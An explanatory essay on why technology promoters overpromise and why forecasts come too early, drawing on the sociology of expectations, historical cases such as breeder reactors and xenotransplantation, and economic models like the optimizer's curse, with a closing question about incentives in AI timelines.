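# Why technologists overpromise, and whether the same incentives distort AI forecasts

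## What is overpromising, and what else makes a forecast come too early?

Overpromising means promising more, or sooner, than the promiser's own evidence supports. People complain of it most around new technologies, because their makers need money, staff and permits years before they have anything to sell. Until then, they can offer only an account of the future. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes how biotechnology and nanotechnology each attracted support this way. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) now draw the same suspicion, that people name early dates for great advances because doing so benefits them.

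Overpromising sometimes benefits the person who does it. But a forecast can come too early, meaning that its date falls before the actual one, for reasons unrelated to gain.

### Expectations, promises, forecasts and hype

An expectation is a publicly shared belief about what a technology will do and when. A promise is an expectation that someone offers as a reason to provide resources or support. These definitions are close to those used in the sociology of expectations, which studies how talk about the future shapes research and investment. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that much of the momentum behind ventures in science and technology comes from expectations and promise, especially when a product has not yet been shown to be useful and needs continued funding.

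Most people use "promise" in a stricter sense. The Making Science Public blog post *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) contrasts the sociologists' usage with the dictionary's, in which a promiser commits to do a specified thing and then does it or breaks her word. The act of promising itself also creates an obligation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and the promiser owes it only to the people she promised. An official who tells a conference that nanotechnology could feed the world's hungry has promised only in the loose sense, and the hungry cannot hold her to it.

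A forecast is a statement of what its maker thinks will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A timeline is a forecast of the date by which a stated capability or product will exist. A forecaster is obliged only to be honest and reasonably careful, but listeners tend to hear a forecast as a promise. The essay *Information vs Assurance* gives the example of someone who tells a friend that he plans to go to a party around nine and can offer her a lift. She hears an assurance, and will blame him if he doesn't turn up and she misses the party. Similarly, a founder who tells investors "we expect to ship in 2028" has made a forecast that has the effect of a promise.

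Hype is a property of a crowd more than of any one speaker. In *Technology hypes*, Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon use the word for a rise and fall in attention and confidence, along with a judgement that the excitement was excessive. The consultancy Gartner drew this pattern as the "hype cycle", a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and levels out on a plateau of productivity. Bareis and colleagues point out that the curve lacks empirical validation. Joly's objection, which is more useful for judging promises, is that if every technology passes through the trough as a matter of course, nobody has to answer for the promises that came before it.

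### When a missed promise is an overpromise

Suppose the founder of an invented company, Corrin Batteries, announces in 2020 that a car battery that charges in five minutes will be on sale by 2025, and it goes on sale in 2031. Gaillard, Mody and Halffman's *Overpromising in Wissenschaft und Technik* (2023) treats the "knowledge context", meaning what people knew at the time, as central to evaluating a promise. By that standard, whether she overpromised depends on Corrin's laboratory records from 2020, not on the six-year delay. If the records gave good grounds for expecting the battery by 2025, the promise failed but was not an overpromise. If they pointed to 2031, she overpromised, and this would be true even if a lucky discovery had brought the battery out in 2025.

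*The Promising Puzzle* starts from the plausible rule that one should promise only what one rationally believes one will do, but this rule seems to forbid promising anything that many people have tried and failed to do. Developing a new technology is nearly always that sort of thing, so a strict reading would make almost every start-up's promise an overpromise. A gentler standard counts a promise as an overpromise only if it conveys more confidence than the speaker's evidence warrants. If Corrin's tests gave a one-in-five chance of going on sale by 2025, it would be fair to say "we are aiming for 2025 and will probably miss it", but not "on sale by 2025".

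One defence of the bolder sentence is that everybody discounts it. Gaillard and colleagues consider this defence for research grants, where all parties may understand that science is uncertain and that some promises will fail, so the real agreement differs from the literal one. Many funders check only the promises that an applicant has tied to named deliverables. One applicant told Gaillard by e-mail that "in general we tend to overpromise in impact sections", and that the team purposely kept some of those promises out of the deliverables to leave itself room. This single anonymous e-mail shows that the practice can be deliberate, but it is little evidence of how common it is. But if readers discount every claim by half, an applicant who writes exactly what she believes looks half as good as she is, and she learns to inflate her claims.

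Overpromising is also distinct from lying. Ayres and Klass, in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, observe that breaking a promise does not in itself make someone a liar, because a liar knowingly misrepresents an existing fact and a promise concerns a future act. However, a person can lie about her intentions or evidence when she makes the promise. Gaillard and Hachana (2025), in *The rise and fall of promises*, list overpromises and deceptive promises as separate practices and find both in the scandal around the blood-testing company Theranos.

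### Five causes of a date that proves too early

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sorts the causes of all forecasting errors into honest mistakes, deception and bad luck. For technology forecasts, the list needs two more causes, because a public date can be too early even if nobody misjudged or misreported anything. Each of the five causes below produces Corrin's missed date of 2025.

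**Deliberate exaggeration.** Corrin's founder has read an internal schedule that ends in 2031, but she tells investors 2025 because a rival has told them 2026. Researchers who study large building projects use the term "strategic misrepresentation" for a knowingly false estimate given to win approval or money, and they have tried to measure it.

**Sincere wishful thinking.** Corrin's engineers add up how long each step would take if it went well, arrive at 2025, and believe it. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, in which people plan from the details of their own project and neglect how long similar projects took. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) classes the more general tendency, optimism bias, as self-deception. This distinguishes it from deliberate deception, but the resulting date is no better.

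**Selection of who speaks or gets funded** can make the forecast the public hears too early, even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten battery companies make honest forecasts, with dates spread evenly from 2025 to 2037, and the average, 2031, is exactly right. Investors fund only Corrin, whose forecast was the earliest, and newspapers interview the founder who got the money. The public hears 2025, which is six years too early.

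**Vague wording.** Corrin's press release promises "commercial readiness by 2025". Readers take this to mean batteries in showrooms, but when 2025 comes, the company takes it to mean a working prototype. A real case comes from cancer research. *The Economy of Promises*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, examines a document from the US National Cancer Institute and finds no explicit claim that nanotechnology will cure cancer by 2015. The document refers instead to "challenge goals" and lowering barriers. A careless reader will still come away expecting a cure by 2015, and the post questions whether it was wise to make that misreading so easy. Vague wording helps the forecaster because the bold reading attracts support, while the cautious one can still be defended at the deadline.

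A forecast can come too early because of bad luck. Corrin's plan was sound and had a four-in-five chance of meeting its 2025 date, but then the only plant that made a key chemical burned down. A forecaster who accurately gives many dates a four-in-five chance will miss about one in five of them without doing anything wrong.

These causes can combine. A founder may pick the optimistic end of a range that her engineers had already made too optimistic, then word the announcement loosely in case it proves wrong. In *The rise and fall of promises*, Gaillard (2024) attributes the high rate of broken promises in science to both the inherent uncertainty of research and the short-term gains scientists get from overpromising.

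### Why outsiders struggle to tell the causes apart

All five causes look the same to an outsider, who sees only that a date was missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of companies exaggerate on purpose and miss 95 per cent of their dates, while honest companies miss half. If a hundred companies each set one date, the 25 exaggerators would produce about 24 misses and the 75 honest companies about 38. A miss should therefore raise an observer's estimate that a company exaggerates from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent, so the company is still more likely to be honest. Asking the company does not help much. Managers typically blame bad luck for poor outcomes, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, and a founder who has deceived herself will sincerely deny exaggerating.

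One could instead look at the forecaster's experience. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) argues that optimism is a believable excuse for a novice but a poor one for professionals who have estimated the costs of many projects and can consult more experienced colleagues, and that if they remain optimistic because it benefits them, they are being deceptive. This argument has some force for professional railway planners, but less for Corrin's founder, who will probably launch her first battery only once and has no earlier launch to learn from.

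A large set of forecasts is better evidence of why forecasts miss than a single one. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that honest technical mistakes should scatter around zero, some too high and some too low, so errors that fall mostly on one side need another explanation. This test is good for ruling out pure chance, but it cannot separate lying from wishful thinking, because both push dates the same way. It also cannot rule out selection, since a researcher who checked only the funded battery companies would find lopsided errors even if every founder had been honest. Luck is a little lopsided in this field too. Accidents delay a product far more often than they speed it up, so a careful forecaster who names the single most likely date will still be too early more often than too late.

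According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, optimism bias explains more where political and organisational pressure is low, and strategic misrepresentation explains more where it is high. Outsiders can observe this pressure. A visible incentive is therefore evidence about the cause of an error, but weaker evidence that there is an error at all.

A remedy for one cause of early forecasts can be useless or harmful against another. *Survival of the Unfittest* argues that accountability restrains deliberate exaggeration, but a penalty for missed dates does little to a founder who sincerely believes hers. She needs to take what psychologists call an outside view, which means setting aside the details of her project and asking how long comparable ones took. A founder who is lying can do the same exercise and choose flattering comparisons. Correcting for selection requires asking the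 nine companies that got no money for their forecasts, along with the engineers who left the field because they thought the problem too hard. Both sides can prevent vague wording by agreeing beforehand on a definition, such as "a member of the public can buy the battery in a shop". Bad luck leaves nothing to correct, and punishing it teaches forecasters to add several years to every date, which makes their forecasts too late.

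### One date, several audiences

Corrin's founder speaks to several audiences besides investors. An early date may appeal to investors and to the engineers she hopes to recruit, who would rather join a company that is about to ship. A safety regulator who hears that five-minute charging is a year away may start drafting rules, so she has some reason to tell him that the technology is distant or ordinary. Rivals' reactions are harder to predict, since an early date might scare them out of the market or make them hurry. Customers reward a company that promises a late date and delivers early.

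Joly finds that promoters present a technology as brand new to investors, policy-makers and patent offices, but as nothing unusual when they want to calm public worries. For example, they tell the first group that genetic modification will create a new society, and tell the public that people have always modified crops. Bareis and colleagues report a similar split among scientists, who readily reject certain visions among themselves but still use them to win money or legitimacy from politicians. Gaillard's *Promising Impact* compares Dutch grant applications from before and after funders required plans for societal impact, and concludes that such requirements can also give applicants an incentive to overpromise systematically.

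So saying that a forecaster has an interest in the answer is incomplete unless we also say which interest and which date it favours. Even then, this describes a motive, whereas an error is a gap between the forecast and what happened. Either can occur without the other. A founder's shares give her a reason to say 2025, and 2025 may still be right, while a retired chemist with no shares may say 2025 and be wrong. Incentive bias is an error that a forecaster makes, knowingly or not, because she gains from it. To establish it, we need some sign that she would have given a different date without the gain.

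For AI, it is unclear even which way the incentives push forecasts. The companies that build the most capable models have a reason to predict rapid progress, because it helps them raise money, but also a reason to play it down, because legislators might regulate a danger that looked close. Safety advocates, who warn of severe harm from advanced AI and work to prevent it, have a more urgent cause if the forecast date is near. A distant date helps the reputations of sceptics, who argue that the field's claims are overstated. Alarming stories can also sell as well as hopeful ones, and Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well. Incentives give people a reason to bias technology forecasts, but we still need evidence on whether they do bias them and, if so, in which direction they push forecasts about AI.

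## How do promises bring in money, people and policy?

Corrin's founder has a reason to name an early date only if doing so gets her something. Sociologists who study expectations try to find out what that is by watching how people respond to statements about the future, without judging whether the statements are true. Brown and Michael call this looking at the future instead of into it.

Much of this work goes back to *Promising technology*, Harro van Lente's (1993) thesis at the University of Twente. He followed expectations in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the rise of membrane technology as a field, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. His central claim is that people turn promises into requirements, so that something a few enthusiasts said could be done becomes something a much larger group has to do. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The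 sociology of expectations in science and technology*, add that expectations coordinate separate groups, such as chemists, machine builders and buyers. Expectations also connect different levels, so that a laboratory's plan, a research council's programme and a government's economic policy all refer to the same future.

### From promise to requirement

A membrane is a thin sheet that lets some substances through and blocks others. Van Lente describes the rise of membrane technology as the growth of a community around the promise of a possible future technology. A hypothetical project to make a membrane that turns sea water into drinking water shows how the promise–requirement cycle would work in such a field.

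A chemist tells a ministry that, with more money, she could get drinking water from the sea by pushing it through a membrane instead of boiling it. The ministry could ignore the promise, but the coastal towns are short of water, so an official puts membranes on the ministry's list of priorities. He may privately think the odds of success are one in five, but the list is public. Because of it, universities start hiring in the subject, a pump maker sends an engineer to the meetings, and a neighbouring government asks why it has no membrane programme of its own.

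Somebody then has to specify how much salt the sheet must keep back. Sea water holds about 35 grams of salt per litre. If the ministry will accept half a gram in drinking water, the sheet has to keep back 34.5 grams, or about 98.6 per cent. The chemist's best sheet keeps back 95 per cent, which leaves 1.75 grams per litre, more than three times the limit. The ministry prints 98.6 per cent in its call for proposals, and every laboratory that wants the money now has to work to that figure, including chemists who promised nothing and thought the idea premature. Much of the duty created by the promise therefore falls on people who didn't make it.

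The ministry's money pays for a protected space, where people can develop a technology without first having to show that it beats what is already on sale. It funds six laboratories for five years, and during that time nobody compares the cost of their water with the cost of water from a boiling plant, which is cheaper. Kirkels (2016), in *Biomass boom or bubble?*, explains that expectations matter so much at this stage because young technologies perform poorly, technically and economically, so there is little else to drive the work.

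In the fourth year, one laboratory reaches 98.6 per cent with a sheet that clogs within weeks. Its staff ask for three more years to develop a coating against clogging, and they tell dairies that the same sheet could concentrate milk. These promises start the cycle again with more people involved. Nobody has had to exaggerate, but an applicant who promised 98.6 per cent in two years would have looked better than a rival who promised it in four.

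French nuclear engineers went through such a cycle, which Joly and Le Renard (2021) reconstruct in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*. A fast breeder reactor can regenerate its own fuel and runs on the main isotope of uranium, whereas ordinary reactors use a scarce one. French scientists came home from a study tour of the United States in 1954 convinced that it was the most promising reactor type. They promised almost inexhaustible energy to a government that expected fast growth and feared a fuel shortage. They got a budget for exploratory research, then specialised teams, then a 24-megawatt experimental reactor, which opened in 1967, and a 250-megawatt demonstration reactor, which reached its planned power in March 1974.

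The next step was Superphénix, an industrial-size reactor that officials concerned with return on investment thought too expensive. They set an ambitious cost target for later breeder plants. The engineers disputed whether anyone could meet it, and the argument led to a revised promise of a cheaper design and a later fleet. Before Superphénix was finished, both sides had reclassified it as an early prototype. The people who made the original promise had therefore replaced it before anyone could check whether they had kept it.

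### An urgent problem and a credible promiser

The cycle can't start until somebody accepts the first promise. According to Joly, people are likely to accept a promise when they already regard the problem as urgent and find the promiser credible. He calls the resulting system an economy of techno-scientific promises because investment and experiments circulate in it along with the talk.

Promoters can offer the same technology as the solution to different problems over time. In the 1980s the promoters of genetically modified (GM) crops presented them as an answer to world hunger, and later to global warming as well. To make genetic modification look like the only option, molecular biologists described conventional plant breeding as an old technique that could bring no further improvements. Promoters can also create urgency by pointing to a race, as European officials do when they warn of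 falling behind, or by presenting the technology as a moral duty. The American official who told a conference in 2004 that nanotechnology could feed the hungry then asked how anyone could ethically choose to halt it.

A promise gains credibility from its makers' past work, from their allies and above all from other specialists, without whose support it rarely survives criticism. Early patents then let scientists turn their reputation into something investors can buy. Joly observes that nobody can really test a promise as broad as "biotechnology will end disease", whereas a particular therapy either works or doesn't. The promise of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive work, is similarly broad. Specific failures can still damage a broad promise. When gene therapy disappointed, American drug regulators and others began to reappraise biotechnology as a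 whole.

Joly and Le Renard point out that a technology has to differ from everything already available to be worth a special effort, but needs a track record to be believable. The promoters of hybrid corn in France after the Second World War resolved this conflict by pointing to American farms, where the seed was already in use.

Regulators respond to promises too. They usually weigh harm now against benefit later, so a larger promised benefit can justify more harm. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes this in British research on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. In the mid to late 1990s, the experiments on primates were among the most severe the law allowed, and very optimistic hopes of benefit justified them. A member of the regulatory body later said that people had "grossly overestimated" those benefits. The promise also influenced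 who sat on that body. Another regulator said it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because everyone expected transplants of whole organs, not brain cells.

The same thing happened with ordinary people's savings in Iceland. The government supported deCODE, a company that wanted to commercialise the nation's genetic records, and pressed for Icelanders to be able to buy its shares on an unregulated market. Many invested large sums, and those who bought shares had also given blood for the research. By the time Brown wrote, the shares had fallen by more than 90% since listing.

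Brown and Michael attribute the lack of restraint to the fact that founders gain from a rise in the share price now, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the loss if the product never comes. By then the founders may have moved to a newer field. A man in a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease suggested announcing a breakthrough to the general public only when it is 12 to 18 months from use. Researchers who did this would spare patients some disappointment, but they would lose the support they need in the years before that.

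### What decades of waiting do to a promise

Promoters often have to keep support for decades, and Joly and Le Renard argue that the era in which they do so matters. Following the historian François Hartog, they distinguish a "modernist" period, when most people expected the future to be better than the past, from a "presentist" one, when many see the future as a threat. In the modernist period, promoters could make modest promises. The French plan for corn projected that the area under the crop would grow from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952 and yields from 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare, which together imply about 65 per cent more corn. The plan relied partly on hybrid seed, and once farmers adopted it, production grew far beyond what anyone had expected.

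Half a century later, the promoters of GM corn spoke of feeding ten billion people in 2050 and told the public there was no alternative. Joly and Le Renard argue that promoters inflate their promises partly because the public no longer takes progress for granted, and that the inflated promises then provoke stronger opposition. In France, farmers' groups and consumer organisations gained control of the agenda and turned the discussion to labelling, the spread of pollen and the distance between fields. Each of these became a requirement the crop had to meet, so the conversion van Lente described can also work against a technology.

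The historical claim is based on four French cases, two from each period. The breeder reactor fits it badly, because its promoters made a grand promise when promises were supposedly modest, and they met fierce opposition. Joly and Le Renard respond by dating the start of the change to the mid-1970s. That is reasonable, but it leaves hybrid corn as the only clear example of the older pattern.

### Doubt in the laboratory, confidence one step away

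The people who build a technology may know its problems, but their doubts often don't reach the people who fund it. Brown and Michael explain this with a curve from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missile guidance, which plots uncertainty against distance from the technical work. Uncertainty is high among those who do the work, because they have seen how many things can go wrong with a test. It falls among those who use the results without producing them, such as programme managers and funders. It rises again among outsiders who are committed to a rival technology or object on moral grounds. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough, and the people in it often control the money.

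Scientists who raise funds don't fit neatly on this curve, since they know the problems and still promise confidently. Brown and Michael answer that such a scientist is both a researcher and an entrepreneur, and that as an entrepreneur she is a user of her own findings. They see no necessary contradiction in moving between the two roles. That reading is generous, because someone who doubts in private and sounds certain in public is overpromising in either role.

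The interviews behind this account only partly support the trough. Brown and Michael talked to researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients about xenotransplantation, a field in which one British company had predicted in the early 1990s that clinical trials would take place in 1996. Nearly everyone described early promise followed by disappointment. A kidney surgeon with experience of the immunological work admitted that he and many colleagues had not realised how long it would take. A commercial researcher recalled that people had expected pig organs to behave much like human ones once researchers had overcome the first violent immune reaction, but then other immune barriers appeared. Both were close to the work, and they seem to have shared the optimism at the time. Brown and Michael say that the trough was wider then and included more people. This may be true, but interviews held after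 the disappointment can't show who had doubts beforehand, because people tend to adjust their memory of what they expected to fit what happened.

The interviews are better evidence of what people do with such memories. Brown and Michael call recalling old expectations "retrospecting prospects" and using them to judge new ones "prospecting retrospects". Their interviewees agreed about the past but disagreed about whether it held a lesson for stem cells, then the new hope. The kidney surgeon expected stem cells to face fewer obstacles, reasoning that putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and stem cells were not. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, a centre of cloning research, expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles and blamed the pressure to raise money. The head of a kidney patients' organisation said patients thought stem cells had overtaken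 animal organs.

People who blame a failure on the pig rather than the funding system will trust the next promise. In this small sample, those closest to laboratory work were readier to blame the funding system, and so to doubt the next promise. This difference would help explain why people making promises in a new field find willing listeners soon after a failure in a related one. Brown and Michael add that doubters' predictions also affect the outcome, because a researcher who says that stem cells will disappoint makes it harder for their promoters to win support.

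### How well does the hype curve hold up?

Comparisons between fields give less support to Gartner's hype cycle, a curve of inflated expectations, disillusionment and recovery, than stories like that of xenotransplantation seem to. People often tell the AI funding booms of the 1960s to the 1990s as the same cycle. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than usual) and found that the patterns varied a lot. They also found that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. On this view, a failed trial would do less damage while broad hopes for the field were intact.

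Other cases also depart from the curve. Joly and Le Renard found that when the French breeder programme produced its large prototype, the promise was revised but hope did not collapse. They blame the failure of GM corn in France less on overselling than on opposition that grew after the "mad cow" crisis of 1996. Kirkels studied biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into fuel gas, over a long period because focusing on the peak hides where expectations come from and how they fade.

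Brown and Michael's more basic objection is that users of the curve treat high expectations as the sign that a technology is young, and then explain those expectations by its youth. An analyst who does this can place any technology on the curve and never be wrong.

The sharp fall has a plausible explanation. Brown credits van Lente with the idea that advocates have to sound more confident as problems mount, because admitting the problems would frighten off supporters, until they can't keep it up and confidence collapses all at once. Xenotransplantation in Britain ended roughly like this. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, almost overnight, just as reports leaked that somebody had concealed negative findings. Expectations do rise and fall steeply in some fields, but the evidence doesn't support a standard shape or duration, and still less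 an automatic recovery. Even the rise and fall may be less common than it seems, because scholars who study hype choose fields that had it.

### When a promise helps to make itself true

Some bold promises come true because people believe them, which is the case for tolerating them. Suppose ten firms must each build one part of a new system. A firm that invests gains 3 million if all the others invest too, and loses 1 million if any of them holds back. If it puts the chance that all the others will invest at *p*, its expected gain in millions is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is above zero only when *p* is more than one in four. While every firm puts the chance at 10 per cent, all ten stay out. If a persuasive speaker promises that the system will be built and raises every firm's estimate to 30 per cent, all ten invest and build it. Her promise came true because she made it, although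 it looked unsupported at the time. This complicates the rule that a promise should claim no more than the evidence at the time supports, since the likely effect of the promise is part of that evidence.

Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling at a steady rate and projected that the doubling would continue. Chip designers, equipment makers and software firms could then plan for the next generation of chips on the same schedule, and a company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to do the same. Joly remarks that calling such a pattern a law makes a human schedule look like a fact of nature that people can fulfil with enough money and effort.

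It is harder to say how much of the doubling came from the shared schedule. Components may have shrunk so regularly because physics left plenty of room and smaller chips were profitable. In that case, Moore mostly made a good forecast. Separating the two explanations would require a similar industry with the same physics but no agreed schedule, and there isn't one. Coordination also has limits that the ten firms don't face. Xenotransplantation had plenty of money and belief behind it for several years, but the human immune system kept rejecting pig organs.

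Success is also ambiguous because early funding can help a technology outperform its rivals, even if its promoters were wrong to call it the best choice. Joly draws on economists' work on increasing returns, which shows that a technology can improve through use, as makers learn, production gets cheaper and other products are developed around it. Options without early support may never get the chance to improve. He cites plant research, where investment in genetic modification crowded out ecological farming methods that might have brought wide benefits.

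This makes the theory much better at explaining why people promise than at predicting how wrong they will be. Scientists, officials and companies promoted all four of Joly and Le Renard's technologies in similar ways, seeking allies, public money and a place on the official agenda. Hybrid corn did better than its backers expected. The expected date for the breeder fleet moved into the distant future, and opponents kept GM corn out of French fields. The fourth case, about twenty French trials of "smart grids" (electricity networks with digital controls), succeeded on a small scale, though none was a complete smart grid. Somebody who knew only how people had promoted the four technologies could not have said which promise was too modest, let alone estimated in years how wrong the others were.

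## Can incentives bias an honest forecaster, and has the bias been measured?

As with the ten battery companies, picking the earliest forecast gives a date that is too early even when everyone is honest, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose a funder asks ten equally able teams how long they would need to build a machine. Any of them would need ten years. Their estimates are honest and right on average, but the job is hard to judge, so the estimates vary with a standard deviation of three years, and about two in three fall between seven and thirteen. The funder hires the team with the shortest estimate.

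On average, that team's estimate will be about 5.4 years. A single estimate is as likely to fall below ten years as above it, but the shortest of ten exceeds ten years only if all ten do, which happens about once in a thousand times. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, and 10 − 1.54 × 3 is about 5.4. With two teams the winning estimate would average 8.3 years, and with a hundred it would average about 2.5, although the bell curve fits badly at that extreme because it occasionally produces negative estimates. So as more teams enter a field, the shortest estimate tends to get shorter, even if nobody has become more hopeful and the job still takes ten years.

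James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that also applies to the teams. The winning estimate is no longer than the estimate from the truly fastest team, whose estimate is right on average. The winning team's real time can't be shorter than the fastest team's, so on average the winner takes at least as long as it said. A related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the company that pays most for an oil field is often the one that most overestimated the oil.

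The curse weakens when the teams differ in speed, because the shortest estimate often comes from a team that really is quick. If three teams would need 7, 10 and 13 years, the funder picks the fastest 73 per cent of the time, but the winner still overruns by about 1.6 years on average. The overrun figure follows from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which more than doubled their original estimate for this case. The curse also weakens when the teams share their errors, for instance by all relying on the same promising laboratory result. But then all ten dates are too early, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

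Selection also favours the least accurate estimators. The blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you* that a more uncertain option can rank above a better one. Suppose ten teams make unbiased estimates of how long a ten-year job will take, and the shortest estimate wins. Nine careful teams have a standard deviation of one year, and a careless tenth team has one of five. The careless team wins nearly four times in ten, and when it wins, its estimate averages about five years.

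A funder who understands this can correct for it. If the teams are equally able, she can't tell from the estimates which will be fastest, and she should plan on the average of all ten, which will be within a year of the truth about two times in three. If the teams differ, Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the time similar jobs have taken. For example, if similar jobs average ten years, and both the real differences between teams and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of three years, then half the variance in the estimates is real, and she should move each one halfway back to ten. The shortest of ten estimates would be about 3.5 years, which she should adjust to 6.7, the average time such a team takes.

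Ben-Haim asks where the funder is supposed to get these probabilities. She can look at earlier railways when funding a railway, but for a machine that nobody has built she has to guess what counts as similar. If she shares the field's enthusiasm, she will underestimate how long the machine will take.

### Wanting to look skilled, and wanting to win

Teams notice which estimates win, so the funder's rule gives them a reason to shorten theirs. Economists have studied the subtler case of a forecaster who sells only her forecasts. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) excludes anyone who profits from what listeners do with a forecast, so any distortion in its models comes from professional ambition alone.

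Suppose the public evidence suggests that a technology will arrive in 2050, and one forecaster's own research points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2040. Listeners who trust her can infer from that forecast that her research pointed to 2030. If the technology then arrives in 2040, as she expects, her research will look ten years off. If she forecasts 2045 instead, they will infer that her research pointed to 2040, the year she thinks most likely to be right. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed therefore shifts her forecast towards the consensus.

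Listeners can work this out too, and then shading her forecast stops working. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once listeners allow for her motive, she cannot convey her exact date. At most, she can say something like "sooner than people think" or "later than people think". Her forecasts are no longer shaded, but they are less precise than what she knows.

A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose a newspaper gives a prize to whichever of many forecasters comes closest. Our forecaster is still most likely to be right if she says 2040, but a slightly earlier date is almost as likely to be right, and because it is further from 2050, she would have fewer rivals to share the prize with. When all her rivals reason in the same way, she says about 2038.

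| What the forecaster wants | Her research points to 2030 | Her research points to 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 2040 | 2060 |
| To seem well informed, to listeners who trust her | 2045 | 2055 |
| To win a contest | 2038 | 2062 |

Contests therefore push some forecasts earlier and others later, but they don't make dates too early on average. An early bias requires something that favours early dates, such as a funder who picks the shortest estimate or a newspaper that prefers the most startling one.

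Both results depend on details. If listeners commit beforehand to judging the forecaster only by the size of her error, she does best by reporting honestly. If she knows how good she is and they don't, she may exaggerate her disagreement with the consensus to prove her skill, because skilled people's forecasts stray further from the consensus. If there is almost no public evidence, she gains nothing by shading her forecast towards the consensus. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation model in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but they also behaved in ways the theory did not predict.

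### Why people inflate when nobody is fooled

Grant applicants learn to inflate their claims when readers discount every claim. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers inflate earnings to please the stock market, even though investors correctly discount for it. This was a response to economists who argued that companies would not inflate earnings because investors would see through it. Economists call this behavior signal-jamming.

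In the model, managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by charging prices that will drive customers away later. Investors see the earnings but can't see how much was borrowed from the future. They expect some borrowing and subtract it. If one manager doesn't borrow, investors still subtract the usual amount, and her company's shares sell for less than they are worth. So she borrows as much as investors expect. The shares then sell at the right price, but the company is worth less than if she had not borrowed.

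Stein's equation shows how much a manager's concern for the share price can cost her company. Suppose she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and sells a tenth of her shares each year, and an extra pound of earnings now leads investors to expect 20 pence more in every later year. She will keep borrowing from next year's earnings until the last extra pound this year costs the company (1.1 ÷ 0.9) × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about £1.47, next year. If she ignored the share price, she would stop at £1.10. She therefore passes up investments that would return 40 per cent, although any return above 10 per cent is worth having.

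Stein's model is about earnings, but dates are a close analogy. Suppose investors assume that every battery founder names a date two years too early, and add two years to whatever they hear. If the founder of Corrin Batteries expects 2031 and says so, they will take her to mean 2033. To make them believe 2031, she has to say 2029. Her investors end up with the right date, but she has overpromised to a town council that reads "2029" in a newspaper and orders the chargers.

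In Stein's model, the rising cost of borrowing limits how much managers inflate earnings. For promised dates, the limit is the penalty a founder suffers for missing one, and if that is small, the inflation can grow well beyond two years. No founder can stop alone, so a remedy has to reach all of them at once, as a common rule for auditing schedules might. Stein also thought that start-ups feel less pressure over earnings than mature firms, because investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings. Those investors have to rely on other signs, and promised dates are among the few available, particularly when investors pay out money in stages.

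### What economists and stock analysts do

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for a contest effect among professional economists. In their model, all the economists hold the same beliefs. Regular users of forecasts follow everyone's record closely, but occasional users go to whoever did best last time, so an economist benefits from being the only one who was right. The economists therefore publish different forecasts, in proportions that match the real odds. If the chance of a recession is one in ten, about one in ten economists predicts a recession, although they all think it unlikely.

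To test the model, Laster and colleagues used twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth from the survey Blue Chip Economic Indicators. The average of the forecasts was more accurate than almost any individual's, yet many forecasters regularly made predictions far from it. Those whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest. This fits the model, but firms that depend on publicity may simply hire people with unusual opinions. The test also measured only distance from the average, so it doesn't show whether publicity makes economists too hopeful or too gloomy.

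Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a test for exaggeration that doesn't require knowing how forecasters are paid. An honest forecaster's errors should be unrelated to her forecasts, since she would have used any pattern in the errors to improve the forecasts. If she exaggerates, her high forecasts will tend to be too high and her low ones too low. Most studies have found signs of exaggeration, and the most carefully controlled studies of company earnings forecasts found it clearly.

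It is harder to say whether strategy causes the bias. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) find that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, and explain this by psychology. A forecaster who gives too much weight to what she has just learned will make the same errors as one trying to win a prize. Eva and Winkler, economists at the US Federal Reserve, doubt that many of these patterns are real, because rules that seem to predict forecasters' errors often fail on new data. But a steady bias in interest rate forecasts held up in their tests.

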